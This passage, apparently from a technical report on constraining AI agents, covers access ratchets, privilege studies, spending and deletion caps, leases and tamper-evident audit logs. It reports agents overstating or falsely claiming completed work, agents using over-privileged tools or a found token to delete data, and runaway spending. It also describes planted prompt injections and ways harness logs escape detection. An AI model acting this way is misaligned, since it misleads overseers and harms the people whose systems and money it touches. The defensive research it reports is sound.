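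A flat ban on the combination rules out some useful jobs. Silverlock's finance agent has to fetch a report from an outside payment processor and compare it with two confidential ledgers. The Trust Ratchet, which takes abilities away from a run as it proceeds, lets the agent do both, provided that the outside connection closes in between. It works in this order:

1. Before the run, the company's policy names the events that trigger the ratchet, the abilities that each event removes, and the programs that must apply the change.
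2. The agent requests the processor's report. The harness fetches it, finds that policy classes it as protected, and holds it where the model can't read it.
3. The access system moves the run from a "Baseline" state to a "Restricted" one. The agent keeps the two ledger reads and one fixed type of message to the finance channel, and loses its connections to the processor and the processor's support desk.
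4. The harness cancels work that began under the old state, and the network closes the affected connections. Each program discards its stored decisions and confirms that it has adopted the new state.
5. When every confirmation has arrived, the harness releases the report to the model. If one is missing or late, the report stays where it is.

The agent then reads the ledgers, including the memo with the planted instruction to send the account history to the support desk. If it tries to follow that instruction, the harness blocks the request, and the network separately blocks a direct connection. The only other way for the agent to send data out is the message to the finance channel, which has room for a status and some totals but no free text, so the agent could not copy the account history into it.

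The confirmations in step 4 matter because agents act quickly. If the harness released the report before the network had finished closing connections, the agent could send it out. The drawback is lost flexibility. Silverlock concedes that a broad policy will refuse harmless actions along with harmful ones, especially while the company's data labels are coarse.

For the nightly repair, an ordinary program could download the project's packages, close the connection to the mirror, and only then show the agent the private code. If the agent then needed a newer version of a package, it would have to end the run and leave the download to a new run. If outdated packages cause many of the failed builds, the company may prefer to keep the mirror open and accept the risk.

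### How much excess access there is

The best-known figure on excess access comes from Koishybayev and colleagues, who found that 99.8% of the GitHub workflows they examined had more privilege than they should. This was mostly because GitHub at that time gave every workflow write access to its repository by default. Only 900 of the 447,238 workflows specified any permissions, and 62% of those chose read-only access.

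The figure shows that almost everyone leaves a generous default unchanged, but the study did not test what access each workflow needed. Some of the workflows probably did need write access, because the sample came from repositories in which GitHub's automation account had been active. The data end in July 2021 and cover fixed scripts, not AI agents.

Developers' habits in setting permissions have improved slowly. Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, compared two versions of 18,938 workflows from popular, active repositories. The share that set no permissions fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024. Only 9.5% set permissions separately for each job, as good practice recommends. A company that wants its agents to have narrow access should therefore make that the default, since few people will ask for less access than they already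 have.

Scripts use the same permissions every time, but an agent with several permitted tools chooses among them and may choose a more powerful one than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 544 invented scenarios. Each gave the agent a task and six simulated tools, three ordinary and three with wider powers, any of which could do the job. The simulation made ordinary tools fail at first with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted the scenarios in which the agent used a powerful tool within five turns while at least one ordinary tool remained untried. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small model Qwen3-8B, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

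The agents mostly chose powerful tools after ordinary ones had failed. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only five scenarios, but used one in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models and found that a powerful tool was the first choice in just 0.2% to 12.9% of cases. A build-repair agent encounters failures constantly, so the rates after failure are more relevant to it.

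In the rerun, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues also tested whether information helps by adding each tool's privilege level to its description. In some runs they told the model to prefer the least privileged tools as well. For Qwen3.5-397B, the labels and instruction together cut the rate from 38.4% to 2.9%. But the model still ended up using a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios, usually after trying each ordinary tool once, although a second attempt would have worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever used one, but without the added guidance it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it tended to report the errors and stop. Labels and instructions take little effort and are worth adding, but leaving the powerful tools off the list removes the choice altogether.

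These rates come from simulated tools and from models that now have successors. They also cover only the clear cases because, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes, the reviewers for the 544 scenarios discarded any in which it was uncertain which tool had more privilege. Real choices often involve that uncertainty. To find out why a build failed, an agent could have read access to the logs of all 60 repositories, or permission to rerun one build. Neither includes the other, so "least privilege" can't be used to choose between them, and the company has to decide which it minds less.

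### Software that narrows the list

A person can write one list for a nightly repair. An assistant whose tasks change by the hour would need a new list for each task, and it may be impossible to write that list in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. Until the agent has read the email, nobody knows that the job involves summarising other messages and posting to Slack.

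In Progent, a language model turns the user's request into a list of rules about tools and their inputs, such as a rule that allows Slack messages only to Alice. An ordinary program checks every tool call and blocks any that no rule allows. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the rules. A solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true together, then determines whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones did not. A change needs approval if they would, and otherwise takes effect at once. Only 6% of changes needed approval in the tests.

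Shi and colleagues ran Progent with GPT-4o on two collections of prepared prompt-injection attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without the defence. In these runs the system accepted every request for wider access, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each later expansion, no attack succeeded in the tests. Most of the attacks that succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task required, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two apart without knowing beforehand which to trust.

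*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that handwritten rules are prone to error, and that hostile text in a tool's output could lead the model to loosen rules it wrote itself. The solver's check in Progent's current version, from May 2026, addresses the second problem only if whoever approves the expansions looks at them. Silverlock's design avoids this problem by never widening access during a run, so it can't handle Alice's email in a single run.

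*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with access that agents gain through skills, which are bundles of instructions and code that people install to give an agent a new ability. One skill for tracking work hours also collected the user's command history and sent its report to an outside Telegram account. SkillScope replays a task without a suspect action, and if the task still succeeds, the action was unnecessary. It also treats an action as excessive if the user's request did not authorise it.

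Nearly 10% of 68,312 public skills (6,590) had at least one action that went beyond the task. SkillScope then rewrote skills to run such actions only when a task called for them. This reduced the number of excessive actions by 88.56%, and the agent still completed every task in the evaluation. A company that installs skills should count each one as another entry on the list, regardless of its description.

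### Old entries and missing ones

A correct list becomes outdated when someone adds a tool, a token gains a permission, or the build server acquires a new secret. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call properly from keeping access minimal for as long as a grant lasts. An agent may use a permission once, for a good reason, and still hold it months later.

The usual reply is to revise the list from records of use, as Silverlock proposes for task templates. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a rule for when to revise it. If the agent has needed the same extra permission in at least a set share of its recent tasks, the software proposes adding it to the agent's standing access. If a standing permission goes unused throughout a review period, the software proposes removing it. For example, if the company sets the share at one third and the build-repair agent has asked to read the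 shared library in 12 of its last 30 runs, the owner receives a proposal to allow that reading permanently. A person still decides, because the count shows that the work needs the permission but not that it is safe for the agent to hold it all the time. Parkinson and colleagues would also make extra access draw on a budget and expire like a lease.

Records of use help keep an access list current, but they do little to complete it, because the harness logs only the requests that go through it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated file, and no review of earlier permitted requests would have revealed that token. Parkinson and colleagues say their most demanding assumption is that every route by which the agent can act passes through the system that issues its access. A tool with its own credential breaks that assumption, as does a server that has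 kept an old token.

The company therefore has to search for such routes, starting with the files it gives the agent. Even a fresh copy of a repository may contain a credential. Koishybayev and colleagues found what looked like plain-text secrets in workflow files and alerted the owners of 333 repositories. Most never replied, but 11 confirmed that they had exposed a secret by accident. A search of this kind can't prove that no routes are left.

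Starting with an empty machine leaves much less to search. The company adds only what the repair needs and examines each addition, so uncertainty remains about only a handful of systems, mainly the build server, the mirror and the code-hosting service. Listing everything is far harder for an assistant that works through an employee's own account, because the list has to include everything the employee can reach. The employee never uses much of that access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Microsoft, which sells tools for managing permissions, in which people and programs with cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

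## What do limits on money, actions and time prevent?

An agent tidying up a shared computing cluster deleted about 200 workloads (the jobs and programs running there) in 90 seconds, according to Sachin Malhotra's talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (2026). Malhotra works on the team that maintains Anthropic's systems for building and testing code. The agent had picked out workloads it considered useless, but one step of its command returned nothing, so the filter disappeared and the command matched everything. The deletions affected about 20 engineers. Some of the workloads were long training jobs, and some of those may not have saved their progress.

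A list of permitted operations would not have prevented this. The agent's job was to delete workloads, and it used its human operator's token, which allowed every deletion. Without that permission, a person would have had to do the cleanup.

A neighbouring team later capped deletions at a fixed number per hour for each kind of resource and each namespace, which is a section of the cluster that often belongs to one person or team. The cluster checks the count before each deletion. People can bypass the cap in exceptional cases, but the bypass command does not work inside an agent session, so an agent that needs it has to ask a person to run it.

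### How much a refilling budget allows

A cap of this kind works like a budget that refills. Suppose it holds at most B actions and refills at r actions per hour. Each deletion uses up one, and an empty budget means refusal until some of it has come back. The agent can use whatever is there at the start plus whatever arrives later, so in T hours it can carry out at most

B + rT

actions. If the cluster had allowed 30 deletions with a refill of 30 an hour, the faulty command would have removed 30 workloads in its 90 seconds, because less than one more would have arrived in that time. Left alone, the agent would still have reached 200 after five hours and 40 minutes. The cap slows the damage enough for someone to notice, but if nobody looks, the damage continues.

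The effect of a limit also depends on what it counts. Malhotra's estimate that a rate limit would have stopped the loop after a few tens of workloads is right if the limit applied to the agent's total, or if most of the workloads shared a namespace. But if 20 engineers each had ten workloads in their own namespace, a limit of 30 per namespace would have stopped nothing. The company therefore needs a limit on the agent's total as well as on each namespace. Limits per namespace are still useful because they can be generous in the agent's own namespace and strict in a shared one.

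### Tying the count to an identity

To limit an agent's actions, a system must identify which agent took each one. In Malhotra's example, an agent that supplies its own name with each request can use up the allowance for "Sachin" and start again as "Sachin two". The agent might do this without bad intentions, after finding that a request works under another name.

In Malhotra's design, a proxy runs beside every agent session and holds the real credentials. It adds an identity and a session number to each outgoing request, and the agent can't edit either. When the agent starts a job on the cluster, the cluster labels the job with the same identity. Any child jobs inherit the label, so they all draw on one budget. Parkinson and colleagues similarly have sub-agents share their parent's budget.

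The stamp covers only requests that go through the proxy. If the agent finds a token in a file and contacts a service directly, as the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did, its requests count against the token owner's limits or nobody's.

### Stopping the spending before the bill arrives

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent with full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. In May 2026 it tried to scan DN42, a hobbyists' network. It rented five large servers, then repeatedly reapplied its setup template, duplicating everything it had set up. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later agreed to accept $1,894. Members of the network thought a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

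Some other large bills have less to do with agents. In a $14,000 case that InfoQ also covers, attackers had stolen the keys. *Bedrock and a hard place* (Speed, 2026) reports that a customer was charged $30,141.33 in one month for using Claude through AWS, but nothing shows that an agent was running in a loop. The customer had turned on AWS's alerts for unusual spending, but they didn't go off because the charges passed through AWS Marketplace, which the alert service didn't monitor, as Last Week in AWS explains. AWS (2026) closed this gap in August.

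*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed budget overruns, drawn from public reports about 21 agent software projects between 2023 and 2026. The most expensive was about $2,150. The full catalogue has 110 entries, including requests for missing budget features, and retry loops were the most common mechanism across them. Khan searched for projects with this problem, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how often they happen.

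A budget alert would not have saved the DN42 operator much, because AWS's budget tools rely on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old. InfoQ recommends an alarm on the creation of servers, which AWS logs within minutes, and a rule that blocks large servers.

For model calls, the harness can do better by reserving the cost before it sends each call. It knows the length of the prompt and sets the maximum length of the reply, so it can work out the most the call should cost. If the run has spent S, calls in progress have reserved R, and the next call could cost up to e, the harness sends the call only when

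S + R + e ≤ $20

When the reply arrives, the harness replaces the reservation with the actual cost. Suppose the build-repair agent has spent $18.40, and two sub-agents each request a call that could cost $0.90. The harness sends the first and refuses the second, because both calls together could bring the total to $20.20, which is over the limit.

The harness has to check the balance and reserve from it in a single step. Otherwise two sub-agents can read the same balance before either has reserved anything. When Khan let sub-agents share an unprotected counter, they overspent in all 30 trials, but they never overspent when the counter had a lock.

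Khan's default method reserved four to six times what calls actually cost, so a run could stop with money left. Counting tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) exactly nearly removed the excess but added about one to two seconds per call. The calculation also fails for some reasoning models, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the maximum reply length doesn't limit. The agent's own forecast is no substitute, since *BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether agents can predict what they will use, found their estimates too optimistic and unstable from one turn to the next.

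### Which providers enforce a hard stop

Caps enforced by the provider are a useful second layer because they hold even if the company's harness miscounts. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes alerts, which send a notification but let traffic continue, and hard limits, which make requests fail. A hard limit applies to an organisation's or project's monthly spending, though spending can slightly exceed it. Google has offered monthly caps for projects that use its Gemini models since March 2026. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, warn that these caps take effect after a delay of about ten minutes and that customers pay for the overrun. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud adds AI spend caps & early anomaly alerts*, reports that Google Cloud added caps on selected services in July.

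A monthly cap does little to limit the cost of one bad run, as Microsoft points out when presenting its own system for controlling the cost of each run. If the company allows $600 a month for 30 nightly repairs, the first night's run could use all of it. Anthropic offers a cap on each session, which fits this case better. According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, the platform stops sending new model requests once a session's cost reaches its budget, although the request in progress finishes. The session then pauses with its files and conversation intact, and the customer can resume it by raising the cap. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* also describes a cap on each developer's spending per day, week or month.

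Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, counts five such controls from the main providers in about ten weeks of summer 2026. Baker's employer, Torii, sells software for managing subscriptions and has an interest in finding gaps in these controls, but each provider clearly can cap only what it bills. An agent that uses two providers therefore has two separate allowances.

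Providers also change which limits they offer. In October 2025, forum user ea016 complained in *OpenAI removed budget limits from their API, you can only get warnings* that OpenAI had dropped its hard limits some months earlier. According to Baker, OpenAI restored them on 22 July 2026. A company that relied only on those limits would have had no cap in between, and might not have known it.

None of these caps on model spending covers what an agent buys. The DN42 bill was for servers, so a $20 limit on model calls would have barely reduced it. Improvado, which sells marketing software, points out that an agent that manages advertising can also spend the advertising budget through a single credential.

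An agent that has to buy things should get payment authority for one purpose, not the company's card. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, does this with mandates, statements that the user signs cryptographically. An intent mandate sets conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. A cart mandate approves particular items at a particular price. Amazon's AgentCore service more simply gives a payment session a maximum amount and an end time. *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* explains that the service can also add up an agent's purchases during a session and, once they reach the limit, refuse the next one, even if it is small. A signed mandate shows that someone authorised the spending, but the agent can still buy the wrong thing within its terms.

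### Ending a run, and everything it started

Ending an agent's process after a 90-minute limit doesn't necessarily end what the agent started. A test server may keep running in the background, and a job on another machine almost certainly will. If someone had only switched off the DN42 agent, the servers would have kept running and costing money.

The company can handle most of this by giving each run a temporary machine and destroying that machine when the run ends. Anything running outside the machine must be stopped separately. For example, *RSIGym* (2026), an environment in which agents carry out AI research, stops training runs already in progress when an agent's budget runs out. A time limit on an agent's run doesn't stop a program that someone runs later. In *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code Generated by Google AI Studio*, a user reports that code from Google's app-building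 agent called a paid service in an endless loop, which produced a large bill in June 2026.

Access should also have a time limit. A lease is a grant of access that expires by itself, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it. Parkinson and colleagues propose shorter leases for more powerful access, such as 60 minutes to read a repository and 20 minutes to write to it. Existing products are less flexible. GitHub can issue a token that covers only named repositories and expires after an hour. A 90-minute repair would need a second token, while a 20-minute repair would leave its token valid for another 40 minutes unless the company revoked it.

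### Charging for access by the minute

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which combines leases and budgets. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, up to a boundary set by its owner. Every minute the agent holds borrowed permissions uses up part of a refilling budget. The borrowed access ends when the lease expires, the agent gives it back, or the budget is empty.

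The price per minute depends first on power, for which their example weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The system then multiplies the total by

1/(1 − p)

where p measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination of access. Take the rule against combining untrusted input, sensitive data and an outward channel. A session with one of the three has p = 1/3 and a multiplier of 1.5. With two, the multiplier is 3. The third would make it infinite, and the system refuses that request regardless of the budget.

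In the worked example, an agent handles a failed build in a public repository. It has already read comments from strangers, so reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds an outward channel, which raises the rate for reading and writing together to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes, then borrows write access for another six. Repeated requests raise the rate, so the second six minutes use 14 units a minute. The agent uses 93 units in all. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

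Here the earlier formula limits power multiplied by time. With a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 a minute, an agent can use at most 900 units in an hour, unless its owner approves more. In the simulated theft of private code, the agent borrows one repository after another, and its use of the budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute until the budget runs out. It then loses access to all eight repositories, after holding each for 11 to 18 minutes. Meanwhile, the owner receives one request for 22 more repositories, which is easier to recognise as strange than 22 separate requests.

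Nobody has tested elastic least privilege in practice. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, and they leave open whether agents would respond to the prices. The idea of pricing access goes back to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. The report proposed a token representing the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document for a day. Later designers worried that such budgets would burden people with constant decisions. A model can compare prices without tiring, but it has no inherent incentive to save. An attacker could also use up the budget to block legitimate work. The enforced limit doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but Parkinson and colleagues say it "limits exposure rather than harm", because private data can leak in seconds.

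### Charging for what cannot be undone

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) sets limits on irreversible loss. Before an action takes effect, trusted software estimates the loss that would remain after every refund, repair or cancellation. It adds this estimate to running totals for the agent, the workflow and the whole organisation, and refuses the action if any total would exceed its limit.

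The main difference from an ordinary cap is that all the agents share one total. Mohammadi simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, in a company that could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a day. When a supplier's price jumped, many agents decided to buy at once. Every order was within its own cap, but losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents and the same tolerance, they averaged 48 times the limit. The shared budget counted 52% of each order's value against the total, a cautious estimate of what the company couldn't recover, and kept losses within the limit in every run.

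The shared budget let through only 14% of the purchases in the rush, and afterwards routine orders had to wait for it to refill. Its protection also depends on accurate charges. When attackers passed off final payments as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. When the price jump also made orders harder to recover, losses exceeded it in 59%, while the recorded total still looked safe. Mohammadi regards pricing as the main unsolved problem. The evidence comes from a simulation with invented prices, so it supports the argument for a shared total better than it supports any particular charge.

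Elastic least privilege would charge the same for a minute of write access whether the agent deletes one file or 200 workloads. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want a ban or separate approval for access whose misuse can't be undone. The irreversibility budget would instead charge for each workload according to what its owner stood to lose, and could refuse the first deletion. But this requires information about which training jobs have saved their progress. A simple limit on the number of deletions doesn't require that information, so it is much easier to build, and it would have reduced the damage in Malhotra's case.

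### What a cap lets through

A limit of one deletion an hour still allows an agent to delete the production database once. A spending cap may not detect the deletion. tianpan.co's *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* (2026) explains that cost controls usually monitor traffic to the model, while another part of the system carries out the agent's actions. The cap can therefore stop the agent just after it has sent the wrong refund. Malhotra would require a second key for any action the agent can't reverse, whatever the budget.

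Small permitted actions can also add up. O'Reilly's *The price of adoption euphoria* describes a hypothetical agent that keeps customers from leaving by always offering the largest discount it is allowed to give, 15%. No offer breaks a rule, but after a thousand of them the company has lost its profit. In one of Mohammadi's simulations, an attacker who spread a series of actions over three budget periods got 72% of them through, because the budget reset each period. Longer budget periods and an alarm on the total across runs make this harder.

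A cap tight enough to prevent all of this would also stop useful work, because agents are expensive even in normal use. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) cites research that found agents' coding tasks used 1,000 times as many tokens as chatting about code, mostly as input. The harness resends the whole conversation at every turn, so if each turn adds k tokens, the model reads about kn²/2 tokens over n turns. A repair that takes twice as many turns therefore needs about four times the input, although providers often charge less for repeated text. A cap can also do harm if it stops an agent halfway through moving data between systems. Work that might hit a cap should be in a form that someone can safely abandon or resume, such as an unmerged branch.

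### Caps for the nightly repair

The build-repair agent needs a few limits beyond its original three, because each push to its branch starts another build. If that build fails and the failure starts another repair, the agent gets a new $20 without anyone approving it. The company can prevent this by starting repairs only from the nightly schedule and limiting the number of runs as well as what each run can use. The last three values in the table are starting points, which the company should adjust based on what successful repairs have used.

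| What the company limits | Limit | Where it enforces the limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model spending | $20 per run | The harness, before each call | No new calls; the branch stays for an engineer |
| Time | 90 minutes per run | The system that created the test machine | It destroys the machine and revokes the token |
| Pull requests | Three per run, with no refill | A proxy in front of the code-hosting service | The proxy refuses |
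| Pushes | Ten per run | The same proxy | The proxy refuses |
| Runs | Two per night | The scheduler | The build waits for an engineer |
| Total model spending | $1,200 per month | The model provider | Requests fail |

The monthly figure is 30 nights of two runs at $20 each, so it should matter only if another limit has failed.

These limits suit one repository. If the company used the agent in all 60, one fault in the package mirror could break every build on the same night, just as one price jump set off all of Mohammadi's purchasing agents. If each agent ran twice, together they could spend $2,400 and open 360 pull requests by morning without exceeding any per-run limit. Before expanding, the company would need a nightly limit shared by all the agents, perhaps $200 and 20 pull requests.

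## Can an agent be watched without relying on its own account?

Suppose the build-repair agent reports at the end of a run that it has fixed the build, all tests pass and a pull request is open. The company can compare this report with two other kinds of records. The harness, the proxy and the network log what the agent requested, such as a push to a particular branch. The code-hosting service and the build server record the results, including which branches changed and which version of the code the tests ran on.

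These records can disagree without any deception. If the agent pushes a good repair to the wrong branch, it may report success and the proxy will log a successful push, but the build will fail again the next night. The code-hosting service shows that the repair never reached the right branch, and the proxy's log shows which branch it went to.

### How often agents' reports are wrong

This kind of mistake is common in real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 agents' reports to developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. It also describes a separate set of cases in which agents admitted an error after a user objected. In one, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different repository from the one the pull request tracked.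 In another, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but it applied to the older version, which was still running.

The agents in both cases had done real work, which makes such reports easy to believe. Yang, He and colleagues classified 339 admitted errors and found that 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing collections of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, although every collection fitted within the model's context. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the unread files. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed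 a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the reviews demanding, so ordinary tasks may produce lower rates.

Agents make some false reports because they don't check their work. In the robot tasks of *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed attempts by claiming completion, and Codex 70.9%, usually without looking at the scene again. In the experiments for *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents also made false reports when they ran into obstacles such as broken tools, hiding their failures or claiming operations they had never performed.

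How often agents falsely report success also varies with the setting. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared customer-service agents' closing messages with the state of the database. An agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund had gone through when the database contained no refund. Agents falsely reported success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 48% of failed retail tasks, but only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. A second party who can check may discourage false reports, but Advani tested only one such setting and doesn't claim to have shown the cause.

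Agents' reports of failure seem more reliable than their reports of success. In part of *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports of completion but none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion. The sample is small, but it suggests the company should put most of its checking into reports of success.

An agent's progress reports during a run can also be wrong. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the current stage correctly at only 5.8% to 11.5% of checkpoints in the middle of a task. The newer GPT-6 Astra was right at every such checkpoint in one test, but at only 48.1% of checkpoints after completion.

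Even if an agent reported accurately in all these tests, its report could not be the only record of its actions. As Silverlock points out, an attacker can influence the report through the same text that influences the agent's actions. An instruction planted in a build log could tell the agent to push an extra file and leave it out of the report. An investigator can still use the report to understand the agent's work and decide where to look first.

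### Why the harness's log needs a second record

The harness's log is better evidence if the company keeps it where the agent can't edit it. But a harness can also make mistakes. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them, only the harness wrote the record.

SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and requested a single call, but it saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections like this left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The records contained nothing false, but they didn't show that anything was missing.

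Dai and colleagues found the gaps because their test environment kept a separate ledger of what passed between the harness and the model, and of the actions that followed. When they compared the two records, they counted anything found only in the ledger as an omission from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention. On one set of runs, this method caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. On another set, panels of people who read the records without a ledger recognised only 37% of the altered ones.

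*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented example to explain why a second record matters. A firm claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's own signed log lists three such emails, but the mail gateway, which all outgoing email must pass through, lists four. If the log of approvals is complete, one unapproved email from the agent is enough to disprove the firm's claim. The agent's log can't prove the claim, however many approved emails it lists, because it would look the same if the agent had left out an unapproved one. Proving the claim requires a record that would include any unapproved email.

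The fourth email is inconclusive because a person might have sent it from the same account. Zhao wants the gateway to record which program sent each message.

The company can make the same comparison for pull requests. Let P be the pull requests that the proxy recorded during a run, and S those that the code-hosting service shows from the agent's account:

S \ P = pull requests that bypassed the proxy or that it failed to log

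P \ S = requests that the proxy allowed but that produced no pull request

If both sets are empty and S contains at most three pull requests, the run stayed within its limit.

### What each entry should contain

An entry should let an investigator find out what the agent did and for whom, without having to interpret the agent's prose. It should also separate reading from changing. Reading ten thousand records and modifying them pose very different risks, as Silverlock notes. For the build-repair agent, an entry could look like this:

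| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Nightly repair, first run of 14 November |
| Person on whose behalf | The engineer responsible for repairs |
| Operation | Open a pull request |
| Resource | The repository, repair branch and exact version of the code |
| Decision | Allowed, as the second of three |
| Outcome | The service created pull request 1182 |

Each entry also needs a time, the name of the program that wrote it, and a reference number that the other systems record too. Without the shared number, someone has to guess from the times which entries match.

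The resource field needs enough detail to show what the action affected. Zhao found that a draft internet standard from September 2026 required logs to include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. Without the recipient, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent was allowed to send the email. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system, but Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

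Experts disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to include it, along with any plans the agent rejected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves it out, arguing that reasoning varies between models and may contain private material, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to store it. Reasoning can help an investigator understand why an agent acted, but it can't confirm what the agent did because it comes from the model.

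### Making changes to the log visible

Append-only storage accepts new entries but refuses edits and deletions. A hash chain adds a way to detect changes that someone makes anyway. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, each entry's hash covers the previous entry's hash, the entry's number and its contents:

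hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, contents of entry i)

With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, part of a log might look like this:

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Push to repair branch: allowed | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Merge into main branch: refused | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | Open pull request: allowed | b940 | 2f6d |

Suppose someone hides the attempted merge by rewriting entry 2 as a harmless read. The new entry's hash is 5a03, but entry 3 still contains b940, so a program that checks the chain reports a break. Someone who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate every later hash or delete the last entries. The company should therefore copy the latest hash regularly to a system that the log's administrators can't change.

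The full system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built adds only about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. It also publishes fingerprints of the log on a public blockchain, which is useful when two organisations are in dispute and have not agreed on a neutral party to keep records. The researchers consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits.

A hash chain protects only what the harness wrote. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness falsify its record in 28 runs. It left out a reply from the model in half the runs and invented a sentence in the rest, and the chain passed its check every time.

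### Tracing a fault through a long run

A complete log of tool calls can leave out the cause of a failure. When OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email, such a log would have listed each deletion but not the summary that had omitted her instruction to wait.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes recording every point at which the harness moves information. It identifies eight kinds of transfer, such as adding a web page to the prompt, summarising old messages, saving something to the agent's memory, carrying out an action, restoring an earlier state or passing work to another agent. At each transfer, the harness writes a hash-chained entry to a store the agent can't modify, with the sources and fingerprints of what went in and what came out. An investigator can then work backwards from a bad action to the text that led to it.

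The same entries can prevent some failures. The harness lists the user's restrictions before summarising, then checks that the summary contains them all and blocks or repairs it if any are missing. Ordinary software can match exact names and numbers, but recognising a reworded restriction takes a model call. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which summaries preserved only 17% of users' restrictions on average, so the check would often find something missing.

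The design was tested on 240 runs, half of which had a planted fault. Some faults removed a restriction from a summary, and others let the agent reuse an old approval after the harness had restored an earlier state. The full records revealed 98.3% of the faults, with no false alarms. Checks that needed no model call found 91.7%, and a log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7%. Most entries took 12 to 22 microseconds to write.

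Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault that their records were designed to reveal, which favours their system. They have not yet tested it in production. The low score for tool-call logs is still a useful warning. For the short nightly repair, the company could start by recording the agent's actions and what each summary removed.

### Alarms on the total

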